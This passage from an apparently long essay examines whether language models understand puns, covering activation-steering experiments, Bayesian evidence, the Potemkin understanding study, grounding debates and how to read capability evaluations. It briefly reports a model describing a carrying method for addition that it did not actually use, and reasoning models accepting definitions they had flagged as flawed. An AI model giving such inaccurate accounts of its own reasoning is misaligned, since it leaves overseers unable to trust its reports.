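3. Remove the stick component from the activations while the model reads the reply, then let it write its explanation without interference. The explanation should lose the beating and keep the youth groups. Removing an equally large sandwich component should change nothing.
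4. Add the stick component to the twin's activations, and see whether the model starts to explain a threat of violence.

Limiting the removal to the reading stage is important because, if it continued while the model wrote, the model might be unable to mention sticks even if it had understood the joke. The researchers would then mistake that inability for a failure to understand.

The result of the fourth step can be a single number. Let D be the logarithm of the probability of "sticks" divided by that of "groups", when the model continues a sentence such as "The funny meaning of 'clubs' here is". Then

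share restored = (D with the component added − D for the twin) / (D for the pun − D for the twin).

If D is 2 for the pun, −3 for the twin and 1 after the change, the share is 4/5, so the component accounts for most of the difference in D between the two texts.

If the score for sticks rises but removing the component leaves the explanation intact, the model probably produced the explanation another way, such as by recalling a memorised one. Memorisation is quite possible for an old pun about clubs, so the experiment also needs many new puns. If the score doesn't rise, the probe may have been trained to detect the wrong thing, as the first Othello probes were. The Llama results suggest using a model with at least 70 billion parameters, since the small models rarely produced puns on the harder sentences.

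The same method could test Zangari and Marcuzzo's suspicion that models silently repair broken puns. If models do this, a probe for "drag on" should respond at the end of "Long fairy tales have a tendency to wyvern", and removing what the probe detects should make the model more likely to say that the sentence has no pun.

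## What a correct explanation is evidence of

Nobody has run an experiment like the one with the clubs pun, so for now testers have to judge models by their answers. A correct explanation is stronger evidence of understanding when the model was unlikely to give it without using the relation that makes the joke work.

### Famous jokes, new jokes and broken jokes

Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. Let U be the hypothesis that a model uses the relation in jokes of some kind, M the hypothesis that it only matches patterns, and E the result of a test. Then

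P(U | E) / P(M | E) = [P(U) / P(M)] × [P(E | U) / P(E | M)].

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A result that is equally likely under both hypotheses has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the last column gives the updated belief in U for someone who started at 50%.

| Result | Probability under U | Probability under M | Ratio | New belief in U |
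|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains a famous joke | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 54% |
| Fails on a famous joke | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 20% |
| Explains a new joke | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 | 67% |
| Explains a new joke and rejects its broken version | 0.60 | 0.04 | 15 | 94% |
| Explains a new joke and accepts its broken version | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 36% |

A correct explanation of a famous joke is weak evidence that a model uses the relation the joke depends on. A pattern matcher will usually explain the joke too, because its training text probably contained an explanation. Failure is more informative, since a model that uses the relation should seldom fail on such an easy item. A broken version of the joke is the most informative test because a pattern matcher will normally explain it as if it still worked, as with the librarians. Testers need results on both versions, because a model that rejects everything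 will also reject the broken joke.

These ratios may explain why the PaLM demonstration settled so little. A sceptic who gave U a 10% chance and an enthusiast who gave it 90% would move only to 12% and 91% after a correct explanation of a famous joke. After a pass on the paired test, they would be at 63% and 99%, so both would think U more likely than not.

The ratios for several jokes can be multiplied only if the successes are independent. Ten new jokes at a ratio of 2 each would then give 1,024, which is overwhelming evidence. But suppose there is a 40% chance that the matcher has learned a template that fits all ten. Its chance of explaining every one of them is then at least 0.4, so the combined ratio can't exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5, however many jokes of that type the tester adds. Ten different kinds of joke therefore give much stronger evidence than a hundred jokes of the same kind.

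### Why a few questions are enough for a person

People draw such conclusions about each other from much less evidence. If a student explains the pun about long fairy tales that tend to "dragon", her teacher won't check whether she also finds a pun in "wyvern". *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is reasonable.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" describes an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant text as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f\*, is correct. People's interpretations form a set F_h, which is small because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that any f in F_h that agrees with f\* on all of S must be f\*.

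As a toy example, suppose people get haiku wrong in only two ways. Some think the lines have five, eight and five syllables instead of five, seven and five, and others think any three-line poem will do. Asking whether a 5-8-5 poem about snow is a haiku is then a keystone question, because both groups would say yes and only people who understand the form would say no. But a model that counted syllables correctly and also accepted any poem about a frog would pass the same test, even though no person interprets haiku that way.

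Keystones are therefore valid tests of models if the set of models' interpretations, F_l, is a subset of F_h. When a model passes the keystone but its interpretation is wrong, Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tests 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, including analogy, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. It treats a correct definition as the answer that would normally show understanding. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples, write examples that met given constraints, and edit texts so that they did or didn't illustrate the concept. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on concepts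 that the model had defined correctly.

| | Classifying | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 33 | 62 | 52 |

The published failure rate for classification is 0.55 because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled that column to make guessing score 1. They didn't double the other two. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, an online critique, reasonably calls the doubling confusing but then halves all three columns, which makes the models look better than they were.

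In the best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete an ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

### What the failure rates measure

Some of these failures have little to do with understanding the concepts. GPT-4o failed on 78% of the game theory examples it had to write, compared with 25% for literary techniques and 18% for biases. The game theory tasks had requirements such as a three-by-three table of payoffs, all different, with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse). Even someone who fully understood Pareto optimality would want to work this out on paper. Each model also wrote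 only one example per concept, so its game theory figure is based on at most nine answers.

The models were worse at classifying biases than at writing examples of them. The test items were 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the right answer was the majority vote of three psychologists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet misclassified 31% of these items but made no mistakes when it wrote or edited examples of the same biases. Perhaps classifying was harder because the posts were untidy, and the psychologists may have disagreed about them too.

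The biggest gap in the study is the lack of a human baseline. Its definition of a keystone assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it, but the online critique points out that students memorise definitions to pass exams. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses the more general mistake of scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". Mancoridis and colleagues answer with examples of mistakes that people wouldn't make, but they selected those examples for that purpose.

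They also tried a stricter keystone, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications, but it helped only modestly. But success meant getting ten further questions all right, and a solver who gets each question right 95% of the time would do that only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power).

The Phunny riddles come closer to providing the missing baseline, because volunteers did well on both the real and the broken puns, while o3-mini did well only on the real ones. The result covers only one kind of joke and one way of asking, but it is the pattern of concern in the keystone argument.

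The Potemkin study also had models write an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judge what they had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%, compared with 1.5% for the reasoning model o3-mini and 2% for DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model. Mancoridis and colleagues attribute potemkins partly to such incoherence, but it can't fully explain R1's, because R1 almost always agreed with itself and still got 39% of the written examples wrong.

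They also report a "lower bound" of 0.62 on the potemkin rate, which is double the 0.31 found by an automatic version of the test. In that version, a model answered new questions, altered some of its answers to include a subtle error, and graded the results. The bound isn't strict, because the procedure counted it as a misunderstanding of the concept even when the model introduced an error too slight to matter or missed an arithmetic slip while grading.

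Later work suggests that even definitions are weak evidence of understanding. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could spot falsified definitions. All the models missed the same 69. In 78 other cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one ordinary model rejected. One false definition of a standby system left out the words "in a primary element", so it no longer specified where the failure has to occur. Sometimes a reasoning model noted the problem in its written reasoning and accepted the definition anyway. A reader who knows the term will supply the missing words without thinking, so some of these errors resemble the way models silently repair broken puns.

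Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, dispute the name "potemkin". A fake village has nothing behind its front, but GPT-4o could state the rhyme scheme and detect the bad rhyme. They think language models contain many partly independent mechanisms, so a model may be able to explain something but not do it, or the reverse. In people the two abilities usually go together, so an explanation is good evidence of what a person can do.

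*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Measurements of its activations showed that one pathway had estimated that the answer was near 92 and another had worked out that it ended in 5, which together gave 95. The model had explained a correct way to add, but not the way it had used. An explanation of a joke could likewise give the right two readings and still leave open how the model found them.

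### Whether text alone can carry meaning

Some critics would reject even a perfect record on new and broken jokes as evidence of understanding. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. They define meaning as the link between words and something outside language, above all what a speaker is trying to communicate.

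"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) imagines an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. After studying their messages for a long time, it can imitate one of them. But it has never seen anything the messages are about, so it fails when the other person needs help with something new, such as building a coconut catapult. Similarly, a model trained only on the text of Java programs, without inputs or outputs, would have no way to learn what running a program does.

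One good reply, from *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021), is that "understanding" covers several things. Text is enough to learn how concepts relate, but not how to act in the world. Explaining a pun mostly requires knowing how concepts relate. To explain the pun on "clubs", a model has to connect the word's two senses with the phrases that support them, but it doesn't need physical experience of a stick.

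The other reply is that the argument no longer covers the leading models. Bender and Koller exempt systems whose training data includes more than form, and they accept that tests included with Java code would provide some link to meaning. Developers now train models on images, on people's judgments of their answers, and on problems whose answers a program can check. So the argument may be right about an octopus that learns only from text, but that wouldn't settle anything about GPT-6 or Claude.

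*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and argues that text alone carries some grounding, because a simple linear map can line up a language model's embeddings with those of a separate vision model. This is good evidence that text preserves much of the structure of the visible world, but weaker evidence against Bender and Koller, because researchers normally fit such a map using pictures paired with words, and the octopus has no such pairs.

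Only their point about the speaker still holds for humour. Understanding a joke in their sense includes recognising what the teller intends, and a model could identify both readings of a remark without working out whether the speaker is joking or lying.

### Kinds of understanding, and whether the choice is false

In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could someday understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) report these figures in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* and suggest that the two sides may be arguing about different things. They describe human understanding as relying on compact models of causes, like Newton's account of planetary motion. Language models, they say, rely on an enormous number of correlations, which may be a different kind of understanding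 with its own strengths and weaknesses.

They also explain why tests made for people can mislead. BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, scored close to people on a test of reasoning about arguments. Researchers then found that words such as "not" in the answer options gave away many of the answers. When they removed this cue, BERT's performance fell to about the level of guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer suspect that any test may contain cues that people don't notice but large models can pick up. That possibility raises P(E | M) in Bayes' rule, which makes every success weaker evidence of understanding.

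The best objection to "kinds of understanding" is that any failure can be excused as a different kind of understanding. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) tries to avoid this with a single framework that specifies the questions, answers and explanations on which to judge any system. A claim about a new kind of understanding is also useful only if it predicts where the system will fail. With puns, for example, models seem to be good at finding a link between two words and bad at noticing that no link exists. If so, they should explain obscure jokes well and invent explanations for broken ones, and both predictions can be tested.

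Others think that "understanding or pattern matching" is a false choice. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that a system can learn to reason by imitating successful reasoners, and that much of people's fast, intuitive thinking is similar. Queloz and Beckmann reach a related view. Even if a doctor avoids the word "understand" when deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis, she still has to draw the old distinction under another name, between pattern matching that tracks how a disease causes its symptoms and pattern matching that follows medical phrases.

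This seems right as a point about words. If "pattern matching" covers any computation a neural network learns, then every success of a language model is pattern matching and the label explains nothing. But the two narrower possibilities still predict different answers if we replace "kleptomaniacs" with "librarians". And imitating the form of reasoning isn't always enough. For example, the Claude model described a method of addition it hadn't used.

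### When a failure hides an ability

The same caution applies to wrong answers. Psychologists distinguish competence (what a system can do) from performance (what it does on a given occasion). A student who doesn't know the material can do well by cheating, and a nervous student can do badly on material they know.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction between performance and competence to machine failures. Babies clumsily drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer when psychologists show them objects that seem to float, which suggests that they expect objects to fall. Firestone therefore asks for "species-fair" comparisons, which remove obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

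A defender can blame an obstacle for every failure. Firestone's other example shows how to prevent this. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to talk, but this might be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words but never mastered the grammar. This failure counted as evidence against his ability because signing doesn't require a human vocal tract. Blaming an obstacle is legitimate if somebody names it, removes it and tests again.

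Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, argue that AI researchers usually apply the distinction only to successes. They describe an experiment in which models had to judge whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence. Models often did worse when asked outright than when the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to each sentence. In another case, people beat models at grammar in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions and practice. With a few examples in the prompt, models did as well or better. Millière and Rathkopf also treat the dispute over code and shuffled alphabets as a case of this kind, in which counting was the obstacle.

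They also warn that a model's correct solution isn't necessarily shallow just because people don't use its method. What matters is how widely the method works. A general method of adding is still a way of adding, even if no school teaches it.

Queloz and Beckmann list four ways a model can fail despite having a sound mechanism. The last column lists suggested retests for jokes.

| Problem | Example | Retest |
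|---|---|---|
| The mechanism stays inactive | Some of Llama 3's rules for arithmetic respond only to certain ranges of numbers | Reword the joke and keep its two readings |
| It starts from a wrong picture of the case | A model of Manhattan taxi routes loses its position on unusual detours | State the background facts in the prompt |
| Other mechanisms outvote it | A model detects a valid argument but rejects it because its premises are absurd | Ask for the two words and their senses before the verdict |
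| It has too little room to compute | A model that must answer at once fails where a longer reasoning budget would help | Allow more reasoning |

The taxi example comes from a model trained to predict each turn of a journey. It nearly always made legal turns, but Keyon Vafa, later one of the Potemkin researchers, and colleagues found that its answers implied impossible streets. They concluded that it was far from having learned the map. Beckmann, Queloz and André Freitas then recovered an accurate map from its activations and traced the errors to a weak signal for the taxi's position. Finding a map in the activations doesn't prove that the model uses it, so their case also depends on having traced the errors. The distinction makes no difference to a passenger on a detour, but it matters to a developer because a missing map and a weak position signal need different repairs.

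A model's success can also be misleading because of how the model achieved it. Researchers trained GPT-2 to label film reviews as positive or negative. It did so reliably, but it relied on the names of actors who tended to appear in positive or negative reviews, and swapping the name often reversed the label.

### Reading capability evaluations

Capability evaluations, often exams, test what a model can do, and developers or governments may use them to decide whether to release or trust the model. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) makes the old point that a person can get a perfect score on an exam and still lack understanding, and the keystone argument gives a reason why this risk is greater for models. A model that scores 95% on one random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same exam, but nothing guarantees a similar score on a different task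 that uses the same ideas.

Which kind of error matters more depends on the purpose of the test. A hospital that wants to use a model for diagnosis should worry that a high score may come from shortcuts. It should check how the model does on unfamiliar cases, and on cases where changing one symptom ought to change the diagnosis. When a developer tests whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, the main worry is that the model may have the ability despite a low score. The developer should ask whether the testers tried several prompts, allowed plenty of reasoning and supplied the tools an attacker would have.

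A single score can mislead. GPT-4o rejected far more of PunBreak's altered puns with a better prompt than with a plain question. The lower score better reflects what an ordinary user would have got, and the higher one what the model could do. A useful report on an evaluation would give both, along with the prompts, the limit on reasoning and the tools. It would also say precisely what the model did, such as explain published jokes. Inferring that the model understands humour needs separate evidence from tests of judging jokes, writing them and handling altered ones.

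Queloz and Beckmann note that the documents developers publish with new models increasingly include measurements of activations. These measurements can help identify the cause of a success or failure, but few outsiders can repeat them on a commercial model.

### What the mathematical proofs show

Recall can't explain some recent AI successes. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast programs can approximate the best solutions to many hard problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

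The model had no existing proof to memorise, and Lean would reject a proof that only looked right, so P(E | M) in the likelihood ratio is close to zero. The proof therefore refutes the general claim that language models can only reproduce what they have read, and that claim is no longer a reason to dismiss PaLM's explanations.

Success at proofs is much weaker evidence of skill with jokes than of skill at mathematics. A proof depends on relations that mathematicians can state completely, whereas a joke depends on what a particular audience knows, how words sound and what the teller intends. If models consist of many partly separate mechanisms, a model may be good at one and not the other. Training in mathematical reasoning did improve DeepSeek's scores on cartoon captions, so success at proofs should raise expectations for humour somewhat. But o3-mini's trouble with broken riddles suggests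 that training in reasoning isn't enough.

A model can attempt a proof thousands of times and needs only one attempt to pass the checker, but someone who asks what a joke means usually sees only the first answer, and no program can check whether it is correct. In training, a checker can also reward a model for every correct proof. Rewards for joke explanations have to come from people or another model, and either may accept a fluent wrong answer.

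Jokes with the pun removed could fill part of that gap. If researchers remove a pun and confirm that readers can't find another, any explanation that claims to find one is wrong. A program could then check a model's verdict on whether there is a pun, without judging how funny anything is. Xu and colleagues trained a model in roughly this way on broken picture puns, but it then missed more of the real ones.
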